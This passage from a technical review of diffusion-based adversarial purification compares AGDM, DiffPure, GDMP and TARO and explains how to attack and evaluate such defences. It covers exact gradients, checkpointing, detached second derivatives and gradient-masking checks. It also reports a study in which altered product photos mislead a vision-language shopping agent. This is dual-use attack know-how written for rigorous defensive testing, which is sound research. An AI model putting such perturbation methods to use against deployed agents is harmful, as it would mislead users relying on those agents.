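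AGDM and DiffPure are a closer match, because both noise the image once to step 100. Their standard accuracies differ by 0.35 points, or about two images, so nearly all of AGDM's gain is on attacked images. AGDM therefore seems to help mainly by countering the attack, with little visible effect on semantic drift. If guidance improved classification by preserving the image's content, as Lin and colleagues say, it should also help on unattacked images.

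With the larger WideResNet-70-16, AGDM's robust accuracy was 66.41%, compared with 51.13% for DiffPure and 56.88% for Lee and Kim's purifier. AGDM's lead was smaller when the attack limited the overall length of δ to 0.5. With the smaller classifier, AGDM then reached 85.55% and Lee and Kim's purifier 83.59%, a difference of ten images.

In a separate comparison under AutoAttack, COUP represents ordinary guidance:

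| Dataset and cap on δ | DiffPure | COUP | AGDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.03% | 73.05% | 78.12% |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 78.58% | 83.13% | 86.84% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.19% | 40.62% | 46.09% |

These results are weaker evidence for AGDM because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and because AGDM ran at noise level 70, while Zhang and colleagues ran COUP at 100. The lower level could account for some of the difference. It also explains AGDM's slightly higher standard accuracy of 90.82%, which is still below the 91.03% that Nie and colleagues reported for unguided DiffPure at step 75.

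### ImageNet and unfamiliar attacks

On ImageNet, guidance had a visible cost. The test used a ResNet-50, PGD with EOT, a cap of 4/255 and noise level 75:

| Defence | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained classifier listed | 63.86% | 39.11% |
| DiffPure | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 70.74% | 42.15% |
| AGDM | 68.75% | 45.90% |

AGDM gained 3.75 points of robust accuracy over Lee and Kim's purifier and lost about two points of standard accuracy. If the test again used 512 images, that is 19 more correct labels under attack and about ten fewer without one. The auxiliary network is a likelier cause of the drop in standard accuracy than noise. Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers mislabel more than a third of unattacked images, so guidance towards such a network's output would sometimes move a correctly classified image towards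 a wrong class. Noise probably didn't cause the drop, because step 75 is half the level that DiffPure normally uses on ImageNet.

Lin and colleagues also tested attacks of different kinds on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 at noise level 125. One of them, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly in position instead of changing their colours, so a cap on colour changes doesn't describe it. AutoAttack had a cap of 8/255 in one test and a limit of 1 on the overall length of δ in the other:

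| Defence | Standard | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, length 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained against capped colour changes | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Classifier trained against StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Classifier trained against all three | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| AGDM | 89.3% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 59.4% |

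Adversarial training alone gives little protection against attacks it didn't cover. AGDM doesn't have this weakness, but DiffPure already provided most of the same protection. Guidance added eight or nine points under the AutoAttack tests and 4.4 under StAdv.

### Using the auxiliary network as a classifier

An adversarially trained network is itself a defence, so a defender who has trained f could feed it the received image directly. Skipping the diffusion model would be much faster. AGDM's gain over DiffPure may therefore come from adding a robust classifier, and guidance may be a slow way of using that classifier.

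The CIFAR-10 results give this explanation some support. Lin and colleagues list three adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 classifiers that, without a purifier, reach robust accuracies of 64.95% to 66.01% under the same PGD attack. All three are slightly above AGDM's 64.06%, though their standard accuracies are two to three points lower. Among the larger WideResNet-70-16 networks, one adversarially trained classifier beats AGDM on both measures, with 92.22% standard and 69.97% robust accuracy against AGDM's 90.43% and 66.41%.

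AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD against these classifiers, so PGD alone tends to overstate their robustness. Lin and colleagues therefore judge each defence by the worse of its two results, and on that basis rank AGDM above every other defence in their comparison. But their own AutoAttack table lists another classifier, adversarially trained on images generated by a diffusion model, with 93.25% standard and 70.69% robust accuracy. It is also a WideResNet-70-16, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is more than four points above AGDM's under PGD. On CIFAR-10, a defender concerned only with this cap on perturbation size might therefore do better to use the diffusion model to generate training data than to purify images.

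On ImageNet, by contrast, AGDM's 45.90% exceeds both the best adversarially trained classifier listed and the best unguided purifier, so neither kind of defence alone explains the result. The benefit of combining the two might explain it. To defeat two defences with different weaknesses, the attacker needs one δ that works against both, and averaging the two defences' class probabilities would create that difficulty without any guidance.

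The tables don't give the auxiliary network's own accuracy, so we can't tell from them how much AGDM adds to it. The closest ablation varies λ under AutoAttack with the overall length of δ limited to 0.5. Raising λ increased AGDM's robust accuracy and lowered its standard accuracy. Adversarially trained classifiers used directly are known to have the same trade-off, so the ablation shows that the network's properties carry over to the purifier, though not that guidance is the best way to use them.

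A decisive experiment would keep the auxiliary network, the ordinary classifier and the noise level fixed, and attack each of these systems separately:

- the auxiliary network on the received image;
- the auxiliary network on the output of the unguided purifier;
- an average of the auxiliary network's class probabilities and those of the ordinary classifier after unguided purification;
- AGDM.

If the average reached about 64% robust accuracy at the same standard accuracy, guidance would be unnecessary. If AGDM stayed clearly ahead, the way f shapes the image would matter. Because GDMP has no network, the three-way comparison can't separate the effect of robust training from the effect of comparing network outputs. Running AGDM again with f trained at λ = 0, which is ordinary training, would separate them. Switching off each of AGDM's two guidance terms in turn would show how much each contributes.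 The label term alone might supply most of the gain, and matching the received image would then contribute little.

### When the auxiliary network is wrong

Suppose an attacked image shows a frog, but f gives "frog" a probability of only 0.3. Partway through purification, denoising has removed some of δ, and f gives "frog" a probability of 0.6 for the intermediate image. The guidance reduces the distance between the two outputs, so it pushes the probability back toward 0.3 and the image away from "frog". If f had given the attacked image 0.8, the guidance would push the same intermediate image toward "frog".

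Matching therefore preserves the network's error along with its correct outputs. In one respect this is worse than COUP, whose guidance switches to the true class if denoising puts that class ahead. AGDM's reference stays fixed for the whole run because it is the network's output on the received image. If that output is wrong, the guidance opposes recovery at every step, and more strongly as the image improves. Denoising may still recover the true class, since guidance at s = 1 is only one of the influences on the image.

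How often this happens depends on the attack. If f is about as robust as the adversarially trained classifiers in the CIFAR-10 comparison, an attack aimed at it would make it mislabel roughly a third of the images. An attack aimed only at the final classifier would mislead f less often, which may be why guidance raised accuracy against StAdv. A classifier trained against capped colour changes kept only 4.8% accuracy when StAdv targeted it directly. If f had similar training, StAdv perturbations aimed at f should have made guidance lower accuracy. The increase suggests that the perturbations targeted the ordinary classifier and left f mostly correct.

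An adaptive attacker would add a term to the loss that rewards a large change in f's output on the received image. As with COUP, the attack must also differentiate through the guidance. Common implementations of classifier guidance compute the gradient on a detached copy of the image, so an attack run through such code would omit the gradient through the guidance without any warning.

The λ ablation and the three-way comparison report only overall accuracy, so neither shows what happens to images that f mislabels. To find out, a tester can split the attacked images by whether f labels them correctly before purification, then purify both groups with and without guidance, using the same random noise. If matching preserves errors, guidance will raise accuracy on the images f labels correctly and lower it on those f mislabels. The tester should compute the attacks against the guided purifier,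 because attacks made for the unguided one would leave too few mislabeled images.

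## Testing a guided purifier

Several purifiers in the earlier comparisons lost 20 points or more of robust accuracy when another group attacked them with better gradients. To avoid publishing an overstated robust accuracy, a tester should finalise the entire defence, attack all of it until accuracy stops falling, and then compare it with an unguided purifier that is equally accurate on unattacked images.

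### Fixing the defence first

The settings to fix include the noise level, the number of runs and reverse steps, the guidance strength at each step, the number of random draws, and the rule that turns the draws into one label. If any of them changes later, the attack has to start again, because perturbations made for the old version may fail on the new one simply because they weren't made for it. The tester should also choose the settings on one set of images and report results on another. In their study of AI agents that read screens, Lin and colleagues chose settings on 200 web-shop pages and confirmed the main results on pages showing different classes of product.

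The rule for combining draws strongly affects accuracy. Suppose a single draw gives an image its true label 60% of the time and one particular wrong label otherwise. A majority vote over 21 draws then gives the true label about 83% of the time. If a single draw is right 40% of the time, the vote is right about 17% of the time. Voting therefore helps on unattacked images, where most draws are right, but hurts on images where the attack makes more than half of the draws wrong.

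This may be why Lee and Kim found that combining many purification runs raised standard accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same. With noise up to step 200, combining 40 runs raised standard accuracy by 8.17 points. If the guided purifier's result is a vote over 20 draws and the unguided purifier's result comes from one, the vote alone could produce a gain of that size, so both need the same number of draws and the same rule for combining them.

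### Gradients through every step

PGD with EOT needs gradients through the whole purifier and the classifier. Computing them normally requires storing the intermediate results of every network call. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 reverse steps in 40 gigabytes of memory, but DiffPure uses 100 steps on CIFAR-10.

Gradient checkpointing saves memory but takes more time. The forward pass stores only the image at each reverse step and discards the network's intermediate results. The backward pass starts from the last saved image, repeats that one step, computes its gradient and moves to the step before. This gives the exact gradient, but each network call runs forward twice instead of once. The repeated step must reuse the original random noise, including any noise in the reference image for distance guidance, or the attacker's gradient will not match the original run.

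The protocol in *ADBM* uses checkpointing and is a good reference for other tests. It runs PGD for 200 iterations with 20 draws each, on 512 random CIFAR-10 images with the 8/255 cap, and repeats the whole test three times. The paper compares it with earlier attacks on unguided DiffPure, though not all with the same classifier. The BPDA figure comes from a WideResNet-28-10, and the figure for the shortened copy from the larger WideResNet-70-16:

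| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Adjoint gradients, as in the original paper | 71.29% |
| Exact gradients, with too few iterations or draws | 53.52% |
| Shortened copy of the purifier | 51.13% |
| Exact gradients, 200 iterations, 20 draws | 45.83% |
| The same with 40 draws | 45.64% |
| The same with 400 iterations | 46.16% |

Repeated tests differed by about 1.3 points, and doubling the draws or the iterations made no difference larger than that. An attack that used exact gradients but too few iterations or draws left accuracy at 53.52%, so exact gradients alone were not enough.

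The full attack calls the diffusion network 400,000 times per image (100 reverse steps × 20 draws × 200 iterations), not counting the repeated calls. With the same number of draws and iterations, GDMP's four runs of 36 steps would take 576,000 calls.

A purifier with fewer reverse steps takes much less compute to test. With DDIM, a sampler that adds no noise during the reverse process, DiffPure had 41.21% robust accuracy with 100 steps and 42.16% with five. The five-step version lost only about one point of standard accuracy, and an exact attack on it takes 20,000 calls per image. But a guided purifier can't just switch to this sampler, because guidance scaled by Σ disappears without sampling noise, as it did in Wu and colleagues' test at η = 0. Rewriting the guidance term to avoid this would change the defence being tested.

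When even checkpointing takes too long, the attacker can compute δ on a shortened copy of the purifier, as Lee and Kim did. The total guidance in the copy must be about as strong as in the original. GDMP roughly maintains this total automatically, because Σ grows when several steps merge into one. MimicDiffusion's guidance has no such factor, so a copy with a tenth of the steps applies about a tenth of the total guidance unless the attacker multiplies the guidance strength by ten.

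The attacker should also try copies of several lengths. Lee and Kim found that more denoising steps usually made the attack slightly stronger, but could weaken it when the noise went up to step 200. They recommend the shortened copy over the adjoint method when exact gradients are unavailable. Their results for SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model, show that adjoint gradients can make a defence look more robust than it is. Under AutoAttack with those gradients, SODEF had 57.76% robust accuracy, compared with 53.69% for its classifier alone. With exact gradients it had 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

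### Checking that the attack worked

An attack may need more iterations against one purifier than against another. In the agent study, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B chose one of five products on a web-shop page, and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong product. Lin and colleagues computed the attack through the purifier for 60 iterations, then checked convergence on 20 pages by continuing to 180 iterations and adding a restart. With an unguided purifier at a fixed noise level, the extended attack lowered accuracy from 95% to 80%, so the first attack had stopped too early. With a version of the purifier from *Divide and Conquer*, accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95%.

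A defence can look robust because the attacker's gradients are useless. This is called gradient masking, and it needs a separate check. A larger cap on the perturbation allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so accuracy should never rise as the cap increases, and it should fall close to chance when the cap is very large. On ten pages, accuracy behind the fixed-level purifier was 80% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 35% at 128/255, compared with 20% for guessing. These results rule out completely useless gradients, but ten pages are too few to detect a moderate weakness.

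Both checks on a guided purifier are worth repeating with guidance off. If accuracy keeps falling with more iterations only when guidance is on, the guided purifier needs a longer attack. If accuracy stays high at a large perturbation cap only when guidance is on, guidance is probably hiding the gradient. An attack that uses the purifier's gradients should also lower accuracy at least as much as one that doesn't, but in the tests of contrastive guidance it lowered accuracy less.

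### The missing second derivative

Guidance can also drop out of the attack because of how software handles gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, explain the error for purifiers that repeatedly adjust an image z to lower a loss ℓ:

z_{k+1} = z_k − η · ∇ℓ(z_k)

Here η is the step size. To see how a change in the input affects the output, the attacker needs the derivative of this update, which is

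I − η · ∇²ℓ(z_k)

where I is the identity matrix. The second term contains second derivatives because the update already contains a gradient. In PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, the function that computes ∇ℓ returns it as a fixed number by default. The purifier still works normally, but the attacker's derivative shrinks to I, as if the adjustment did not depend on the image. Setting the option create_graph=True keeps the dependence.

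This weakens an attack. Suppose a purifier halves any change along 99 directions at each update and leaves one direction alone. After ten updates, only about a thousandth of a change along the 99 directions remains. If the classifier is equally sensitive to all 100 directions, an attacker whose δ has a limited overall length should put all of it into the preserved direction. But the detached gradient is equally large along all 100, so the attacker spreads δ evenly over them, and only a tenth of its length lies along the preserved direction.

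Averaging over more draws does not help, because every draw is missing the same term. Wesego and Rooshenas re-tested two versions of CLIPure, which purifies images by repeatedly adjusting them using the image-and-text model CLIP. The reported robust accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 cap were 91.1% and 88.0%, but both fell to 0.0% when Wesego and Rooshenas restored the second derivatives.

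They derive the error for purifiers of this kind, not for guided reverse processes. But a guided reverse step has the same structure, so the same mistake should be possible there. If g is the guidance gradient, the derivative of the step's mean with respect to the current image is

∂μ/∂x_t + s · Σ · ∂g/∂x_t

and detaching g removes the second term. With squared-error guidance, ∂g/∂x_t is just a constant. The larger loss is the short route back to the input that the reference image provides at every guided step, with weight (2/N) · s · Σ · √ᾱ_t. Detached guidance closes all of these routes in the attacker's gradient, although δ still travels along them in the real purifier.

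When guidance uses a classifier, the missing term depends on the network's second derivatives, which can be close to zero even in correct code. A WideResNet is linear in small regions around each image, so nearly all of its second derivative comes from the final step that turns scores into probabilities. That part is close to zero when the classifier is almost certain. An attacker can get a more useful gradient by starting the search from several weak perturbations that leave the classifier unsure.

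A tester can find a detached term without reading the code. The tester fixes all random noise, changes the input by a tiny amount in some direction, and measures how much the classifier's loss changes. The gradient should predict this change, so a clear mismatch means the gradient is missing a term. If the mismatch disappears when s = 0, the missing term is the guidance.

### TARO and its guidance strength

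Wesego and Rooshenas also propose a purifier, TARO, which adjusts the image directly instead of running a reverse process. At each update, it adds noise to the current image at two or three levels and has a diffusion model estimate the clean image from each. The high-noise estimate contains less of δ but also less detail. The low-noise estimate keeps more of both. With two levels, TARO combines the estimates into a target

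u = u_high + γ · (u_low − u_high)

and moves the image a little towards it. In the main CIFAR-10 tests this happens 20 times. The guidance strength γ (unrelated to the γ in GDMP's schedule) sets the balance. At γ = 0 the target is the high-noise estimate, and at γ = 1 it is the low-noise estimate. Above 1, the target goes past the low-noise estimate and exaggerates whatever the high-noise one lacks.

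With three levels, the target is the noisiest estimate plus two weighted corrections. The correction from the noisiest estimate to the middle one has weight γ, and the correction from the middle estimate to the finest has weight γ².

The basic version has no term that pulls towards the received image, so δ enters only through the starting point, but the guidance can still amplify it. Suppose the low-noise estimate keeps 40% of δ and the high-noise one keeps 10%. The target then contains 40% of δ at γ = 1, 55% at γ = 1.5 and all of it at γ = 3. Fine detail grows in the same way, so choosing γ is difficult for the same reason as choosing the strength of distance guidance. Increasing γ helps only if the two estimates differ more in detail than in δ.

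Wesego and Rooshenas varied γ on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and two noise levels. The last column adds a loss term that penalises disagreement between the two estimates:

| γ | Standard accuracy | Robust, cap 8/255 | Robust, length 0.5 | Robust, length 0.5, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.28% | 73.56% | 57.48% | 75.51% |
| 1.0 | 91.46% | 85.93% | 63.40% | 85.28% |
| 1.5 | 93.09% | 87.04% | 69.33% | 89.05% |
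| 2.0 | 92.96% | 79.68% | 72.91% | 86.39% |
| 3.0 | 91.46% | 55.79% | 66.27% | 74.86% |

At γ = 1, the high-noise estimate cancels out of the target. Raising γ to 1.5 added 1.6 points of standard accuracy and 1.1 points of robust accuracy under the 8/255 cap, where repeated trials at γ = 1.5 varied by 1.8 points. Combining two noise levels therefore had little effect on robustness to this attack. At γ = 3, standard accuracy was the same as at γ = 1, but robust accuracy was 30 points lower, so standard accuracy alone can't show that guidance is too strong.

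The results for the two limits on δ are hard to reconcile. Every other purifier in the main comparison did better when δ was limited to a length of 0.5 than under the 8/255 cap, but basic TARO did much worse. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that length-limited perturbations are smoother and more spread out. Yet a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by only about 2.3/255, well within the 8/255 cap. If their explanation is right, an attacker under the cap could use the same perturbations, and the 87.04% figure is much too high. Testing the length-limited perturbations that satisfy the cap would settle this.

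In the main test under the 8/255 cap, TARO had 93.41% standard and 88.27% robust accuracy with two levels, and 93.45% and 88.57% with three. The attack was short, with 20 iterations and 20 draws, and it used a single step to approximate the gradient through the series of updates. Robust accuracy under BPDA was almost the same, 88.90%, so the approximate gradients may have added little.

TARO's update treats the target as a constant. This is legitimate in the purifier, but an attacker who copied the code would get no gradients through the diffusion network. Wesego and Rooshenas checked for this problem by no longer treating the target as a constant. Robust accuracy was then 86.51%, which is within the variation between trials. The check used the same short attack, so it does not rule out other weaknesses in the gradients.

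They also ran AutoAttack with gradients through the full series of updates, on 128 images:

| Purifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O, one noise level | 89.84% | 74.22% |
| TARO, two noise levels | 90.62% | 71.09% |
| AAOpt | 89.06% | 85.54% |
| TARO with AAOpt | 91.01% | 87.50% |

Basic TARO scored 17 points lower than in the main test and classified four fewer images correctly than a purifier that uses one noise level. AAOpt, an earlier method by Wesego and Rooshenas, adds a second network that has learned what adversarial perturbations look like. Adding TARO's noise levels to AAOpt increased the number of correctly classified images by only two or three, so most of the combined method's robustness seems to come from that second network.

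The combined version also kept 90.10% accuracy on 64 images under a low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure to 0.0%. No version has a published result under the *ADBM* protocol. AutoAttack has usually been weaker than PGD with EOT against purifiers that use random noise, so 71.09% is best read as an upper bound for basic TARO.

### Comparing at equal standard accuracy

Distance guidance and a lower noise level both keep the output close to the input. Guidance might therefore raise standard accuracy and lower robust accuracy only as much as a lower noise level would. To check, the tester should measure the unguided purifier at several noise levels under the same attack, then see whether the guided purifier has higher robust accuracy at the same standard accuracy.

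*ADBM* provides such measurements for unguided DiffPure, using DDIM with five reverse steps:

| Noise level | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 110 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 130 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 140 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

If a guided purifier had 91% standard accuracy at step 150, it would be three points above the last row. An unguided purifier also reaches 91% at step 120, so the guided one would need more than 44.53% robust accuracy, not 49.02%, to show that guidance helped.

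In the same paper, GDMP with its distance guidance had 93.16% standard and 22.07% robust accuracy, while unguided DiffPure with 100 DDIM steps had 93.50% and 41.21%. The standard accuracies differ by about two images, but GDMP's robust accuracy is 19 points lower. Guidance may not account for the whole gap, because the two purifiers also differ in noise level and number of runs. GDMP normally uses four runs to step 36, and DiffPure used one run to step 100.

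In the agent study, Lin and colleagues use a stricter form of this comparison, called matched clean cost. For each purifier, they try a simpler method at a range of settings and choose the setting that loses the most accuracy on unattacked inputs without losing more than the purifier does. The simpler method is then at least as accurate as the purifier on the unattacked inputs used for matching, so a purifier that wins has not done so by giving up more accuracy on them.

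The test covered two purifiers that estimate from each input how much noise to add, or where to add it. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, and changed a product photo by up to 64/255, which is visible. The method from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* kept 56.7% accuracy on 60 attacked pages, while a fixed noise level of 0.175 kept 75.0%. Both had 90.5% accuracy on unattacked pages. On 273 new pages, the fixed level was ahead by 17.9 points. Under attack, the estimated noise level rose by only about 1% over the altered photo.

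The purifier from *Divide and Conquer* adds more noise inside a mask that follows the model's attention. Removing the mask changed accuracy by 3.3 points on attacked pages (95% interval −1.7 to 9.2) and by 1.6 points on the new pages. Neither the estimated noise levels nor the mask added robustness over a single fixed level.

Lin and colleagues did not test distance or class guidance, and the attacks in this comparison were not designed to account for the purifier. The finding still shows that a plausible way of adapting to the input can fail to outperform a single well-chosen noise level, so tests of guidance should include the same comparison under an adaptive attack.

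### Reading the results

The table below separates the label flips that guidance repairs from those it causes, using invented numbers for 1,000 images that the classifier labels correctly without a purifier. Both purifiers use the same noise level and the same random noise. A repaired flip is an image that only the unguided purifier gets wrong, and a caused flip is one that only the guided purifier gets wrong:

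| Images (invented numbers) | Flips without guidance | Repaired | Caused | Flips with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Attacked through the unguided purifier | 520 | 210 | 40 | 350 |
| Attacked through the guided purifier | 300 | 50 | 370 | 620 |

The last column equals the first number minus the repaired flips plus the caused ones. In the top row, the flips are semantic drift. Guidance repaired 60 of these flips and caused 10, raising standard accuracy from 90% to 95%. If guidance had no real effect on drift, the 70 changes would split about 35 each way, give or take four, so chance can't explain the result.

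The attacker computed the middle row's perturbations without guidance, so the row gives only the unguided purifier's robust accuracy, 48%. Guidance looks just as good in this row, but the 65% should not be reported as the guided purifier's robust accuracy.

That figure is 38%, from the bottom row. It is lower because, on 370 images, the unguided purifier removes enough of the perturbation for the classifier to find the right label, and the guided purifier does not. This is the result to expect if guidance restores δ. A tester can confirm this by running the unattacked versions of those 370 images through the guided purifier and counting how many the classifier labels correctly. If it labels nearly all of them correctly, drift is not the cause.

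The two purifiers still differ in standard accuracy, so the comparison needs one more run. Suppose the tester lowers the unguided purifier's noise until it also has 50 flips on unattacked images, attacks it again, and finds 40% robust accuracy. The difference from the guided purifier's 38% is 20 images, which could easily be chance. In that case guidance did repair drift, but lowering the noise would have reduced drift as much, with about the same loss of robustness and without the extra computation.
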